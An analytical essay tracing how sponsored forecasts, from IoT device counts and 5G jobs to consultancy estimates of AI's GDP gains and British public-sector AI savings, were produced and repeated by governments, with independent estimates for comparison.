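In the autumn of 2016, attackers used a program called Mirai to take over cameras, video recorders and home routers. Mirai searched the internet for these devices and tried to log in to each with a list of about 60 factory usernames and passwords. The devices it entered formed a botnet, a network that could flood a target with traffic until the target stopped working. In September Mirai's operators knocked the website of the security journalist Brian Krebs offline. On 21 October an attack on Dyn, a company that translated web addresses into the numbers computers use, made Twitter, Netflix, Reddit and other sites unreachable for many Americans for much of the day.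 Three young Americans later pleaded guilty to creating Mirai, but one of them had published its code, so others could use it too.

*Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis et al., 2017) found that the botnet had about 600,000 devices at its peak. Gartner, one of the more cautious research firms, estimated that there were 6.4 billion IoT devices in 2016, so Mirai infected about one in every ten thousand. The forecasters' total therefore gave little idea of the danger, which depended much more on how many devices had easily guessed passwords.

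Binding rules on device security took years. A California law passed in 2018 required each device, from January 2020, to have a unique password or prompt the user to set a new one. Britain published a voluntary code in 2018, and Parliament turned parts of it into law in 2022. The ban on universal default passwords came into force in April 2024, more than nine years after the Walport review described the baby monitor. The European Union adopted its Cyber Resilience Act in 2024, with its main duties applying from December 2027.

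An earlier British law would not have stopped Mirai, because the infected devices were spread across the world and many were already in people's homes, but it would have reduced the number of easy targets added each year afterwards. There is no evidence that the forecast of 50 billion connected devices caused the delay. The FTC's staff cited the growing number of devices as a reason to hold a workshop on security, but the promise of future growth also gave officials an argument for waiting.

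### Industrie 4.0

The German vision of connected devices, Industrie 4.0, initially came without a numerical forecast. On 1 April 2011, days before the Hannover industrial fair, the engineering newspaper *VDI nachrichten* published an article announcing a fourth industrial revolution. Steam power, mass production and computer control had brought about the first three. In the fourth, machines and half-finished products would exchange data, so that a factory could adjust production as it ran and make single items at the cost of mass-produced ones.

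Henning Kagermann, Wolfgang Wahlster and Wolf-Dieter Lukas wrote the article. Kagermann had run the business software company SAP and was now president of acatech, the German academy of engineering. Wahlster headed the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, whose shareholders include large companies. Lukas was a senior official at the federal research ministry, so the vision had a supporter in government from the start.

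Kagermann and Wahlster also belonged to the Research Union, a panel of business leaders and scientists that advised the government on its high-tech strategy. In March 2012 the cabinet made Industrie 4.0 one of the strategy's ten "future projects", with up to €200 million in funding. Kagermann then led a working group with Siegfried Dais of Bosch, which used and sold factory automation. In April 2013 the group delivered detailed recommendations on standards, research and training. Three industry associations set up a joint office to carry them out. In 2015 the ministries for the economy and research took over its leadership and brought in the metalworkers' union, IG Metall.

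Rainer Drath and Alexander Horch, engineers at the automation company ABB, pointed out in 2014 that Industrie 4.0 was the first industrial revolution anyone had announced before it happened. Historians had named the earlier ones afterwards.

*The Vision of "Industrie 4.0" in the Making* (2017), by the German sociologist of work Sabine Pfeiffer, traces the idea to the economic crisis of 2009 rather than to the three engineers usually credited with it. Pfeiffer analysed the documents through which the idea spread. Business leaders in rich countries were worried about the future of manufacturing, and the World Economic Forum and large consultancies were promoting a new industrial age as the answer. She argues that the vision became prominent because influential people and organisations promoted it, not because factory technology had reached a turning point. The Forum made the "Fourth Industrial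 Revolution" the theme of its Davos meeting in 2016, five years after Industrie 4.0 was announced at the Hannover trade fair.

Pfeiffer's evidence shows who promoted the idea and in what terms, but it is weaker on their motives. The technical work also began before the crisis, with researchers and companies in Kaiserslautern building a demonstration "smart factory" from 2005. Both accounts can be true, since engineers may have had a solution ready when the crisis created demand for one, much as Kingdon's theory of policy windows would predict.

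The following forecasts were published after the German government had decided to support Industrie 4.0. In 2014 the digital industry association Bitkom and the Fraunhofer institute for industrial engineering estimated that Industrie 4.0 could add €78 billion to the output of six German industries by 2025. In 2015 the Boston Consulting Group, which advises companies on such investments, forecast about 390,000 additional manufacturing jobs over ten years.

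That same year, the research institute of Germany's Federal Employment Agency and the vocational training institute published an independent estimate. They expected 430,000 new jobs and 490,000 lost ones by 2025, a net loss of 60,000 compared with a Germany that did not adopt the technology. They thought the movement of people between occupations would matter more than the net loss. The estimate was useful to the union and the labour ministry, which were then debating training and working conditions, but it came three years too late to inform the decision to make Industrie 4.0 a national project.

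No statistical office counts Industrie 4.0 jobs, so neither forecast can be checked directly. German manufacturing employment rose until 2019 and then fell, and industrial production had already peaked around the end of 2017. Proponents had expected better, but the pandemic, the rise in gas prices after 2022 and Chinese competition in cars would have hurt German factories however well they were connected. Technical results are easier to verify, such as the common standards for describing machines in software, which competing companies had to agree on.

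### 5G and the street lamp

5G, the fifth generation of mobile networks, can use high radio frequencies that carry a lot of data over short distances. To use these frequencies, American carriers wanted to install hundreds of thousands of small antennas on street lamps and utility poles. Cities owned many of the poles, set the fees to use them and decided how long an application took.

In January 2017 the consultancy Accenture published a study prepared for CTIA, the American wireless industry's trade association. Accenture expected operators to invest $275 billion in 5G infrastructure over seven years, which could create up to 3 million jobs and add $500 billion to the economy. In the study, whose title referred to "smart cities", Accenture advised mayors to make permits faster and cheaper.

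The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was working on the same question with an advisory committee on broadband deployment, where companies held most of the seats. Sam Liccardo, the mayor of San Jose, resigned from the committee in January 2018 and said that the industry was using it to advance its own interests.

In September 2018 the FCC adopted an order that required cities' fees for small antennas to reflect their costs and presumed that $270 a year for each antenna was lawful. The order gave cities 60 days to decide on an antenna for an existing structure and 90 days for one that needed a new pole. Its introduction repeats all three of Accenture's figures but spreads the $275 billion over a decade instead of seven years.

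The legal reasoning in the FCC's order did not depend on Accenture's figures. The FCC relied on a 1996 law that stops local governments from effectively prohibiting telecommunications service, and argued that high fees and long delays had that effect. In 2020, a federal appeals court upheld the order's limits on fees and delays but struck down part of its rules on how antennas may look.

The FCC also cited a study paid for by Corning, which had an interest in the decision because it makes optical fibre. Unlike the $275 billion figure in the order's introduction, the study addressed the effect of the order itself. It estimated that the limits on fees would save carriers about $2 billion and lead them to spend about $2.4 billion more on their networks, which is less than 1% of the $275 billion. Jessica Rosenworcel, the commissioner who dissented from much of the order, did not believe even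 the smaller estimate. She noted that no carrier had told investors that the ruling would change its rural spending.

CTIA's annual surveys can be used to check the investment forecast. Carriers invested about $26 billion in 2017, before they began selling 5G. At that pace they would have invested more than $250 billion over ten years, so the order's version of the forecast was little more than a continuation of normal spending. Investment rose to about $39 billion in 2022 and fell to about $30 billion in 2023, for a total of roughly $190 billion from 2018 to 2023. Carriers will probably pass $275 billion within the decade, but they were well behind the pace needed to reach it in the seven years Accenture forecast.

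Nobody can count the 3 million jobs, because many of them are indirect, like those in IBM's forecast for the 2009 stimulus. Employment at telecommunications companies themselves fell over the period. In April 2019 President Trump nevertheless said at the White House that the industry's investment would create 3 million jobs "quickly".

### Value sold and value added

Qualcomm, which designs phone chips and earns royalties on 5G patents, commissioned a much larger forecast from the research firm IHS Markit. In January 2017 the firm estimated that 5G would enable $12.3 trillion of sales worldwide in 2035, almost as much as American consumers spent in 2016.

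Analysts usually build a market estimate in layers. They start by multiplying the number of devices by a price to get hardware sales. Firms that count devices typically add up manufacturers' yearly sales and subtract the devices that owners have replaced, but many of the remaining devices are never connected. Bill Morelli of IHS Markit told IEEE Spectrum that owners switched on about 90% of communications devices but perhaps only half of the connections built into cars. Analysts then add services. Deloitte's *The Internet of Things really is things, not people* (2015) put that year's hardware for wireless devices at $10 billion and the services they enabled at $70 billion, so the market was $10 billion or $80 billion depending on whether services were included. The last and largest layer is a share of what farms, factories and hospitals sell, which analysts credit to the technology on the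 grounds that they will use it.

Reading total sales as economic growth counts the same goods more than once. Suppose a chipmaker sells a $30 chip to Calder Meters, an invented company that makes leak-detecting water meters. Calder builds the chip into a meter and sells it to a plumber for $100, and the plumber charges a household $160 to install it. Sales come to $290, but the plumber's $160 includes the $100 meter, which includes the $30 chip. Value added is each firm's sales minus what it bought from other firms. It is $30 for the chipmaker, $70 for Calder and $60 for the plumber, a total of $160. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the sum of value added, so it counts the meter once.

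An "enabled sales" figure might also include the household's $400 annual water bill, since the meter now measures the water. The household would have bought water anyway. Even the $160 is not all growth if the household would otherwise have spent it on a new tap.

IHS Markit's economists knew that the $12.3 trillion was not a measure of GDP, and they published a separate estimate of 5G's contribution to GDP. They compared the total contribution from 2020 to 2035 to adding an economy the size of India's, which was then a little over $2 trillion. Qualcomm's headlines used the $12.3 trillion figure, which was for a single year.

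Walport's review had run into the same problem with connected devices. It charts four industry projections for 2020, from Gartner's $1.9 trillion to Cisco's $14.4 trillion, and describes them all as "global economic value added". Gartner's was value added, but the research firm IDC's $7.1 trillion was a forecast of sales. Cisco (2013) had called its figure "value at stake" and assumed that private companies would adopt the technology ever more widely over a decade. An FCDO (2014) blog post, published the day after the review, correctly gave the $14.4 trillion as a total for the next decade. The government's press release had presented it as nearly £10 trillion "by" 2020.

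### Europe's estimate

The European Commission paid for its own study of 5G, led by the British firm Tech4i2, which estimated in 2016 that 5G could bring benefits of about €113 billion a year by 2025 in cars, health care, transport and utilities. The Commission cited the result, rounded up to €114 billion, in its 5G action plan that September, alongside a market research firm's forecast that mobile operators would earn €225 billion a year from 5G worldwide. The first figure measures benefits to users and the second measures operators' revenue, so the two cannot be added or compared.

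The Commission does not sell 5G equipment, but it had a stake in the study it commissioned. It had committed €700 million to a research partnership with companies that do sell it, including Ericsson and Nokia, and was trying to persuade national governments to release radio frequencies early. The consultants' figure is an estimate of 5G's potential, and assumes that governments and operators would build the networks on time.

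Officials have measured 5G coverage but not the estimated €113 billion. The action plan set a target of uninterrupted 5G in all urban areas and along major transport routes by 2025. By 2024 basic 5G reached more than nine in ten households in the Union, but much of it ran on older 4G core networks, which cannot support many of the industrial uses behind the estimate. Operators' experience suggests these uses have been slow to appear. SK Telecom in South Korea, one of the first companies to sell 5G, conceded in a 2023 white paper that the industry had expected too much and that no decisive new service had emerged.

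In January 2022 the European Court of Auditors, the EU's independent auditor, criticised governments for falling behind on the 5G rollout. To explain why the delays mattered, it wrote that 5G could add up to €1 trillion to Europe's GDP between 2021 and 2025 and create or transform up to 20 million jobs. It took both figures from a 2021 study that Qualcomm had commissioned from Accenture.

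## Consultancy growth forecasts in national AI strategies, 2016 to 2026

In September 2016, a few months before it produced the 5G jobs figures for the American wireless industry, Accenture estimated that AI could double the growth rates of rich economies by 2035. The research arm of the consultancy McKinsey published an estimate in January 2017, and the accounting and consulting firm PwC followed in June. All three firms sell advice on adopting AI, so they had a commercial interest in these forecasts.

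The most widely repeated forecast came from PwC, which estimated that AI could make the world economy up to 14% larger in 2030 than it would otherwise be, a gain of $15.7 trillion that year.

### How PwC reached $15.7 trillion

PwC's *The macroeconomic impact of artificial intelligence* (2018) explains the method. PwC's economists needed to know how much AI raises productivity, but no country had measured its use of AI. As a substitute, they used the software, databases, computer hardware and machinery that industries owned between 1997 and 2015. They estimated that when the amount of this equipment per worker rose by 1%, output per hour rose by 0.21% in Britain, 0.51% in the United States and 0.94% in China.

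This step assumes that AI will affect productivity in the same way as the computers and machines of the 2000s. The economists also chose one country to represent each region, such as Spain for southern Europe and Argentina for Latin America. They used each estimate whether or not it was statistically distinguishable from zero.

PwC's economists estimated the effect on consumers separately. With Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, PwC collected nearly 300 possible uses of AI and scored each from 1 to 5 on questions such as how much it would improve product quality, tailor products to buyers or save buyers time. The economists then converted these scores into extra demand. They found quality the hardest to convert because few published figures were available. Yet consumer effects account for 58% of the forecast gain in 2030, or $9.1 trillion.

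Both sets of results went into a general equilibrium model, which represents households, firms and governments in seven regions and calculates how a change in one market alters prices, wages and trade in the others. In the model, better products raise profits, profits attract new firms, and competition lowers prices, so people can buy more. Most of the consumer gain comes from this chain, and much less directly from the better products.

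In the model, the world economy grows from $75 trillion in 2016 to $114 trillion in 2030 without new AI. The extra 14% from AI amounts to about 0.9 percentage points of growth a year.

PwC tested the result by changing some assumptions. The gain fell to $11.2 trillion with slower adoption, $14.2 trillion with a later start, and $15.2 trillion with a 35% smaller benefit from AI to consumers. PwC called $11.2 trillion the minimum across its scenarios. None of these tests changed the estimated link between equipment and productivity, so they could not show what would happen if AI differed from older technology.

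The economists also warned that the gain might not appear in growth figures, because wars, trade disputes or financial crises could cancel it out. The warning is reasonable, but it means nobody will be able to check the forecast against world output in 2030.

### Accenture, McKinsey and a smaller estimate

Accenture treated AI as a new factor of production, alongside labour and capital. It adapted a growth model by the economist Robin Hanson, and assumed that AI would replace half of the labour it technically could while total employment stayed constant. In the model, AI raised American growth from 2.6% a year to 4.6% by 2035, leaving the economy 35% larger. According to PwC's comparison of the methods, only 3.8 of those 35 points came from the usual assumption that a technology raises productivity in general. The rest came from treating AI as an additional workforce and as a supplement to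 the existing one.

McKinsey started from the tasks that make up American jobs, judged which of them machines could do, and estimated how quickly firms would automate them. It expected automation to add 0.8 to 1.4 percentage points a year to productivity growth over 50 years, if every displaced worker found other work and was as productive as in 2014. Adding this to an ordinary economic forecast could count the same gain twice, because McKinsey did not claim that it would come on top of normal growth.

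Governments could also have quoted a much lower forecast. A 2016 study by the consultancy Analysis Group, funded by Facebook, estimated AI's economic effect at $1.49 trillion to $2.95 trillion over ten years, well under 1% of world output a year. Facebook also had a strong commercial interest in AI, so a sponsor's interest does not always produce the largest figure. Officials saw several forecasts from organizations with a stake in AI and tended to quote the high ones.

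### Britain

In March 2017, the British government commissioned a review of the AI industry from Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, and Jérôme Pesenti, who ran the AI company BenevolentTech. The government called the review independent, although Pesenti's company sold AI. The review, *Growing the artificial intelligence industry in the UK* (Hall and Pesenti, 2017), cited an Accenture estimate that AI could add £630 billion to the economy by 2035 and raise annual growth from 2.5% to 3.9%.

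Six months later, the government and the industry agreed a package of support for AI, the Sector Deal. Pesenti, by then a vice president of Facebook, signed the foreword with Hall and two ministers. The deal used PwC's forecast for Britain instead of Accenture's. PwC had estimated that AI could make the economy up to 10.3% larger in 2030, a gain of £232 billion.

Officials changed the wording of PwC's forecast as they repeated it. The UK government's *Introduction to Sector Deals* (2017) said that by one estimate AI "will add £232 billion". The *AI Sector Deal* rounded this down to a "potential contribution of £200 billion or 10% of UK GDP by 2030" and credited it to the AI sector, although PwC had counted gains in every industry that used AI. The government's press release of the same day called it "the £232 billion opportunity". Only the digital minister, Margot James, kept PwC's condition,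 saying in her statement on the AI Sector Deal that AI could add 10% "if adoption is widespread".

The Sector Deal was worth up to £0.95 billion, including £342 million from existing budgets. The £232 billion forecast appears in a passage about research funding, with a footnote to PwC, but officials did not use it to calculate the size of the package. Even if AI added only £20 billion, £0.95 billion would still look cheap. To judge the spending, officials would have needed to estimate how much of the gain depended on it. The Congressional Budget Office had asked that question about health records in 2009. A year after the deal, the UK government's *AI Sector Deal One Year On* (2019) again listed the £232 billion as the country's potential gain.

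### India

In June 2018, NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank, published a discussion paper titled *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*. The paper thanks Nvidia, Intel, IBM and McKinsey for their contributions and Accenture for a "special contribution". It describes AI as a new factor of production, lists three ways that Accenture says AI creates growth, and quotes Accenture's estimate that AI would raise India's annual growth by 1.3 percentage points by 2035. According to Business Standard's *AI could help add $957 bn to Indian economy*, Accenture had said the gain would come only with the "right investments".

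NITI Aayog also wrote that China and the United Kingdom "estimate that 26% and 10% of their GDPs" in 2030 would come from AI. This attributed PwC's forecasts to the two governments and changed their meaning. PwC expected AI to make China's economy 26% larger, which would make AI's share of the total about 21%.

NITI Aayog's chief executive wrote to central and state ministries about the gains from AI. According to Swarajya's *AI can potentially add 1.3 per cent to GDP by 2035*, he cited Accenture's forecast of $957 billion for India and PwC's forecast of $15.7 trillion for the world. But PwC had not modelled AI adoption in a group of countries, including India, because it lacked the data. For India, the $15.7 trillion therefore included only gains from trade with countries that adopted AI, and none from Indian firms using it.

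In India, NITI Aayog opened its argument with the forecasts, but they did little to shape it. It deliberately left out costs and concentrated on areas where private companies would not deliver what society needed. One was agriculture, which McKinsey had ranked in the bottom third of 19 sectors for the value AI could add. The cabinet did not approve the main programme, the IndiaAI Mission, until March 2024, with a five-year budget of a little over ₹100 billion (about $1.2 billion).

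A forecast had a larger role in NITI Aayog's *AI for Viksit Bharat* (2025), a roadmap for the government's vision of a developed India. McKinsey supplied analysis, and two of its partners sat on the ten-member expert council. The roadmap started from the growth the government wanted, 8% a year, which would bring the economy to $8.3 trillion by 2035, compared with $6.6 trillion at the current rate of 5.7%. It then assigned 65% to 85% of the $1.7 trillion gap to AI, with 30% to 35% coming from adoption across industries, at least 20% to 30% from research, and 15% to 20% from technology services.

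The roadmap's global figure, $17 trillion to $26 trillion, comes from the 2023 McKinsey report *The Economic Potential of Generative AI*. NITI Aayog wrote that AI "is expected to add" this amount over the next decade, which turned an estimate of potential into a forecast. The news site AI Spectrum India questioned whether McKinsey's role had tilted the roadmap towards industry's priorities, and pointed out that the cabinet had not adopted the roadmap as policy.

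### Egypt

Egypt went further and made a forecast its target. Its strategy, published in January 2025, aims for AI to contribute over $42.7 billion to the economy in 2030, or 7.7% of GDP, according to Arab News' *Egypt unveils updated AI strategy to boost Middle East leadership by 2030*. PwC had forecast the same two figures for Egypt in 2018. Together they imply an economy of about $555 billion in 2030. Egypt's GDP was under $400 billion in 2024, after several devaluations that PwC could not have foreseen.

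Sources also disagree about what the target measures. The summary in OECD's *Egypt National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) gives 7.7% as the whole information and communications sector's share of GDP, but Ahram Online's *Egypt targets 7.7% AI contribution to GDP by 2030* (2025) reports that the communications minister applied the figure to AI alone. Statisticians already measure the sector, but no country's national accounts list AI's contribution separately. If the target is for AI, officials will need another model to judge whether they have met it.

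### The story that the numbers support

*Talking AI into Being*, Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach's study of the American, Chinese, French and German strategies, helps to explain why governments wanted such figures. All four strategies placed AI in a line of great inventions, described a race between nations and called on the state to lead. But they promised quite different futures. The American strategy relied on companies, the Chinese one gave the state control, and the French and German ones promised AI that would serve the public.

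Britain and India were not in the study, but their documents follow the same pattern. The Sector Deal begins with the invention of writing, the printing press and Britain's wartime computer Colossus, and warns that other countries will seize the advantage if Britain chooses to "wait and see". NITI Aayog thought countries that waited a few years would be unlikely to catch up. A growth forecast fits this argument well because it puts a figure on what a country could lose by waiting, even if that figure is wrong.

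The British and Indian budgets suggest, though, that dramatic language did not always bring money on the same scale.

### The American commission

In 2018 the US Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence to advise the government. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired the 15-member commission. Other members included Safra Catz, the head of Oracle; Andy Jassy, who ran Amazon's cloud computing business; and senior AI scientists from Microsoft and Google. All four companies competed for government computing contracts.

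The commission's final report, in March 2021, made a forecast about rivalry instead of growth, saying that China could overtake the United States as the world leader in AI within a decade if current trends continued. It recommended doubling federal spending on non-defence AI research each year to reach $32 billion in 2026.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, sued the commission in 2019 for access to its records and meetings. A federal judge ruled that the commission had to comply with public records and open meetings laws. In October 2022 CNBC reported that Schmidt and entities connected to him had made more than 50 investments in AI companies while he was chairman. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Defense Department how it had handled the conflict of interest. Schmidt's spokesperson replied that he had followed all the rules, and CNBC found no indication that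 he had broken any. Members had to disclose their finances to the government, but the public could not see the filings.

Congress wanted people who understood AI on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, and in 2018 many of them worked for companies that sold it. But following the disclosure rules did not make the commission's advice independent, and readers of its report could not see how much its chairman, Eric Schmidt, stood to gain. In May 2024, after the commission had ended, four senators from both parties, led by Chuck Schumer, urged Congress to reach its proposed $32 billion a year for non-defense AI research as soon as possible. The government was then spending only a few billion dollars a year on such research.

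### Independent estimates

When governments adopted the consultancies' figures, economists without a stake in AI had published little that could be compared with those figures. A White House report of December 2016 discussed the effects of AI on jobs and productivity but gave no estimate of the total gain. The best-known independent estimate came seven years after PwC's.

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity, the output that an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, by 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year. By a standard theorem, the gain is roughly the share of the economy's work that AI affects, multiplied by the average cost saving on that work. Acemoglu used estimates that AI could help with 20% of work and that firms would find it profitable to use AI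 for 23% of that within ten years, which makes 4.6% of all work. He multiplied this by an average cost saving of about 14%.

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put other published evidence into the same formula that year and obtained estimates from 0.07 to 1.24 points a year, with a middle estimate of 0.68, so the result depends almost entirely on the inputs. Acemoglu's 23% came from a study of computer vision, which firms often have to pay to adapt for each task, while a chatbot can do many tasks without adaptation. His cost savings came from experiments with early chatbots, and AI systems can now do much longer and harder work. He also left out new products and faster scientific research. His estimate is best read as a low one from an early stage of the technology.

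Official estimates since then have been higher. Economists at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, estimated in 2025 that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to British productivity growth. The UK government's *Interim government response to the AI Champions' AI Adoption Plans* (2026) uses this range and values it at £55 billion to £140 billion by 2030. The top of the range is about 60% of the £232 billion that ministers had quoted for the same year. Britain now takes its growth estimate from a body that does not sell AI, but it relied on a less independent source for its estimate that AI might save the public sector £45 billion a year.

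A single headline figure for Britain's gain from AI does not show how much that gain depends on regulation and skills. In the International Monetary Fund study *Unlocking AI-Led Productivity Growth in the United Kingdom*, Bellon, Deb and colleagues (2026) estimated that halving regulatory constraints and training more people in AI skills could together increase the gain in output by two-thirds.

Consultancies continue to publish much larger figures. BCG's *The UK's 1 trillion AI opportunity methodology* cites both Acemoglu and the OECD's economists, but its £1 trillion figure is an estimate of potential because it assumes full adoption.

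### PwC's second forecast

PwC's *AI adoption could boost global GDP by an additional 15 percentage points* (April 2025) gives three scenarios for 2035: a gain of 15 percentage points if companies deploy AI responsibly and people trust it, 8 if trust and cooperation are weaker, and 1 in a pessimistic case. The middle scenario is lower than the 9.8% that PwC had called the minimum in 2018, although it allows five more years. The two studies use different models and baselines, so the new figures don't directly correct the old one, but the 2025 range much better reflects how little anyone knew.

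The new range depends heavily on judgement. PwC's *Value in motion* explains that the team simulated companies that were responsible, typical or reckless in their use of AI. They set the strength of each effect by "T-shirt sizing", in which every step up from extra small to extra large doubles it. PwC's own experts supplied the mix of companies. In the best scenario about two-thirds are fully responsible, and in the worst about two-thirds do no more than the law requires. PwC sells advice on responsible AI, and its press release promoted its software for managing AI agents and its alliances with companies including Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

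PwC also lowered its baseline. It cut a standard projection of world growth by a fifth, to remove any gains from AI already in it, before adding its own estimate of those gains. If the projection were 3% a year, the cut would remove 0.6 points a year, so some of the 15 points may only restore growth that other forecasters already expected. PwC took the one-fifth from a 2011 paper in which two McKinsey consultants estimated the internet's contribution to growth.

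The estimates differ in what they measure, but a rough comparison is possible:

| Estimate | What it covers | Percentage points added to annual growth |
|---|---|---|
| Accenture, 2016 | US economy, by 2035 | 2.0 |
| McKinsey, 2017 | World productivity, over 50 years | 0.8 to 1.4, perhaps including normal growth |
| PwC, 2017 | World economy, to 2030 | About 0.9 |
| Acemoglu, 2024 | US total factor productivity, over ten years | Less than 0.1 |
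| Aghion and Bunel, 2024 | Total factor productivity, over ten years | 0.07 to 1.24 |
| OECD, 2025 | British labour productivity, over ten years | 0.4 to 1.3 |
| PwC, 2025 | World economy, to 2035 | About 0.1 to 1 |

PwC's original rate falls within the OECD's range for Britain, so it may prove reasonable for countries that adopt AI quickly. The stronger objection is that PwC claimed to know the minimum, even though economists using a much simpler formula got results that differed by more than a factor of ten.

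### Productivity so far

The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. That is about the average annual growth since 1947, but faster than the 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019. Britain's official forecaster, the Office for Budget Responsibility, lowered its forecast of annual productivity growth from 1.3% to 1% in November 2025, even after allowing for some benefit from AI.

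Surveys of companies also show little effect so far. Ivan Yotzov, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries for *Firm Data on AI* (2026), and more than four in five said that AI had not changed their firm's productivity over the previous three years. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. Firms took decades to reorganise their work around electric motors, and Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argued in 2017 that AI would also need years of reorganisation before the gains appeared in statistics. AI may already have made a modest contribution to the American figures, but they don't separate its effect from other causes, such as large investment in data centres and changes in who is working.

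## The British estimate of public sector savings from AI, 2024 to 2026

The £232 billion figure that British ministers took from PwC was for a gain across the whole economy. From 2024 they also had estimates of what AI could save in hospitals, schools and government offices. The Tony Blair Institute, Google and the government published four of these estimates, all between £38 billion and £45 billion a year. Britain spent about £240 billion on public sector pay in 2022–23, so each estimate equalled roughly a sixth of the pay bill or slightly more.

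### A third of the tasks

In 2023, officials at the Central Digital and Data Office, a government technology unit, estimated that software could take over almost a third of civil service tasks, which they classed as routine. The National Audit Office published the estimate in March 2024 in *Use of artificial intelligence in government*. The analysis was only indicative, and the National Audit Office noted that the officials had not examined whether the gains were feasible or what they would cost.

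The Tony Blair Institute is a think tank that advises governments, chaired by the former prime minister. Larry Ellison, co-founder of the software and cloud computing company Oracle, has pledged it $375 million. In May 2024, two days before the prime minister called a general election, the institute published *Governing in the Age of AI* (Macon-Cooney, Kakkad and colleagues, 2024) with Faculty, a British company that builds AI systems for clients including the government. The report uses the officials' finding to estimate savings, taking a third of £176 billion, the annual cost of public sector staff outside local government, to get £58 billion a year. Assuming that this gain would build up between 2025 and 2029, and adjusting for inflation, it estimates £199.7 billion over five years, an average of about £40 billion a year.

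The £40 billion is the gain before costs, though the report describes it as the gain after them. Taking account of the £9.2 billion that Macon-Cooney and colleagues allowed for costs leaves about £38 billion a year. A much bigger problem is that the officials' figure of a third described the work of civil servants, while most of the £176 billion pays other people, such as nurses and soldiers. Connected by Data's *Saving money with AI in the UK public sector* (2025) cites a parliamentary answer that put the gain for the civil service at £4.8 billion a year, a twelfth of the £58 billion.

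Macon-Cooney and colleagues also changed the finding as they repeated it. The auditors had reported that almost a third of civil service tasks were routine and that software could do all of those. Macon-Cooney and colleagues wrote in their summary that the government believed AI could improve "up to a third" of public sector tasks, and in a later chapter that AI could replace "at least a third" of routine tasks.

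Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, signed the foreword with Blair, and they wrote that none of the gains would be possible without the private sector. The report advised the government to seek favourable rates from Oracle, Microsoft, Google and Amazon, but left the choice among them to departments. It also recommended that the National Audit Office review how it judges value for money, so that departments would tolerate more failure. The proposal has some merit, since officials who fear criticism may avoid useful experiments, but the people making it had based their headline figure on an analysis that the National Audit Office had just qualified.

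### GPT-4 as the judge

Seven weeks later the Institute published a second estimate, using a different method. Its researchers took about 20,000 tasks from an American government database of occupations and had GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, judge whether AI could help with each task and how much time it would save. They then matched the tasks to public sector jobs in Britain and valued the time saved at those workers' pay.

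The Tony Blair Institute's *The Potential Impact of AI on the Public-Sector Workforce* (2024) reported that AI could partly automate more than 40% of tasks and save a fifth of all staff time. The Institute valued a smaller saving, a sixth of staff time, at £41 billion a year, though news reports often paired that sum with the fifth. The smaller figure excludes 2.3 million workers in professions short of staff, such as doctors, nurses and some teachers, because time saved there would reduce unpaid overtime rather than the wage bill. After subtracting running costs of about £4 billion, the Institute estimated a long-run saving of £37 billion a year.

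Critics objected to using a chatbot to judge tasks. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told the news site 404 Media that text from a chatbot was not evidence, however the researchers varied their questions. The Institute defended its approach, which resembles one that researchers at OpenAI and the University of Pennsylvania used in 2023. Those researchers also had people rate the tasks and compared the two sets of ratings. This is a reasonable check on whether a model reads a task description as a person would, but it can't establish how many minutes a caseworker would save, because the human raters were also guessing.

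The two papers differ most on how quickly the savings would arrive. In May the Institute and Faculty forecast about £190 billion over five years after costs. In July the Institute forecast £15 billion in total over five years, under a rollout it called ambitious. Its researchers now assumed that the work would take two parliamentary terms and that the government would first have to pay for data systems, training and redundancies. Yet both papers gave politicians a figure of around £40 billion a year, which did not show that the Institute had cut its five-year total by more than nine-tenths.

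Some later accounts wrongly credit the £41 billion estimate to the Office for Budget Responsibility, possibly because a footnote beside the figure in the Institute's summary links to the Office's public finance data. The researchers cited these data to express their own estimate as 1.5% of GDP.

Google commissioned its own estimate from the consultancy Public First, which found that generative AI could be worth £38 billion a year to the British public sector by 2030. Google sells AI and cloud computing to public bodies, so this is a vendor forecast.

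### The government's £45 billion

In January 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published its own estimate in the *State of digital government review*, which put the savings and productivity benefits of full digitisation at over £45 billion a year. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, called it a "jackpot". DSIT is not a vendor, but it had just taken charge of the government's digital programme and had reason to want a large estimate.

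The review did not explain how officials had arrived at £45 billion. Nick Davies of the Institute for Government, a think tank, told MPs that the only reference in the paragraph giving the figure led to a parliamentary briefing on the fall in public sector productivity. That briefing could explain why ministers wanted savings, but not the size of the estimate.

Members of both houses of Parliament spent months getting the government to explain how it had calculated the £45 billion. Baroness Jones, a DSIT minister, gave the main components in a written answer of 1 April, which the website Parallel Parliament republished as *Electronic Government* (2025). Automating routine tasks would save £36 billion. *Automating ‘routine tasks’ could save £36bn a year, DSIT minister says* (Dunton, 2025) reports that another £10 billion would come from moving services online and strengthening digital checks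 on compliance. The £45 billion was therefore never an estimate of savings from AI alone, though ministers and companies often used it in speeches about AI.

Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons committee that oversees DSIT, had also written to Kyle, and a junior minister wrote to her about the method on 10 April. DSIT told the committee that it had assumed software could automate "100 percent of routine tasks and 10 percent of non-routine tasks", as quoted by the technology site Fudzilla. POLITICO journalists used freedom of information requests to find out how much work DSIT considered routine. Government Transformation's *Government estimates AI could do 62% of administrative assistant's work* reports that the share was 62% for administrative assistants, the most junior civil servants, and between 23% and 48% for three more senior grades.

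Under DSIT's assumption, AI could take over about 66% of an administrative assistant's work: all of the 62% that is routine and a tenth of the remaining 38%. Nearly all of that result depends on which tasks are called routine. Answering the phone might count, since assistants do it every day, but some callers are confused, frightened or asking about a rule that does not fit their case. When Onwurah asked Davies about the assumption in October, he told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee (2025), "I do not know what a routine task is," and doubted that the government knew either.

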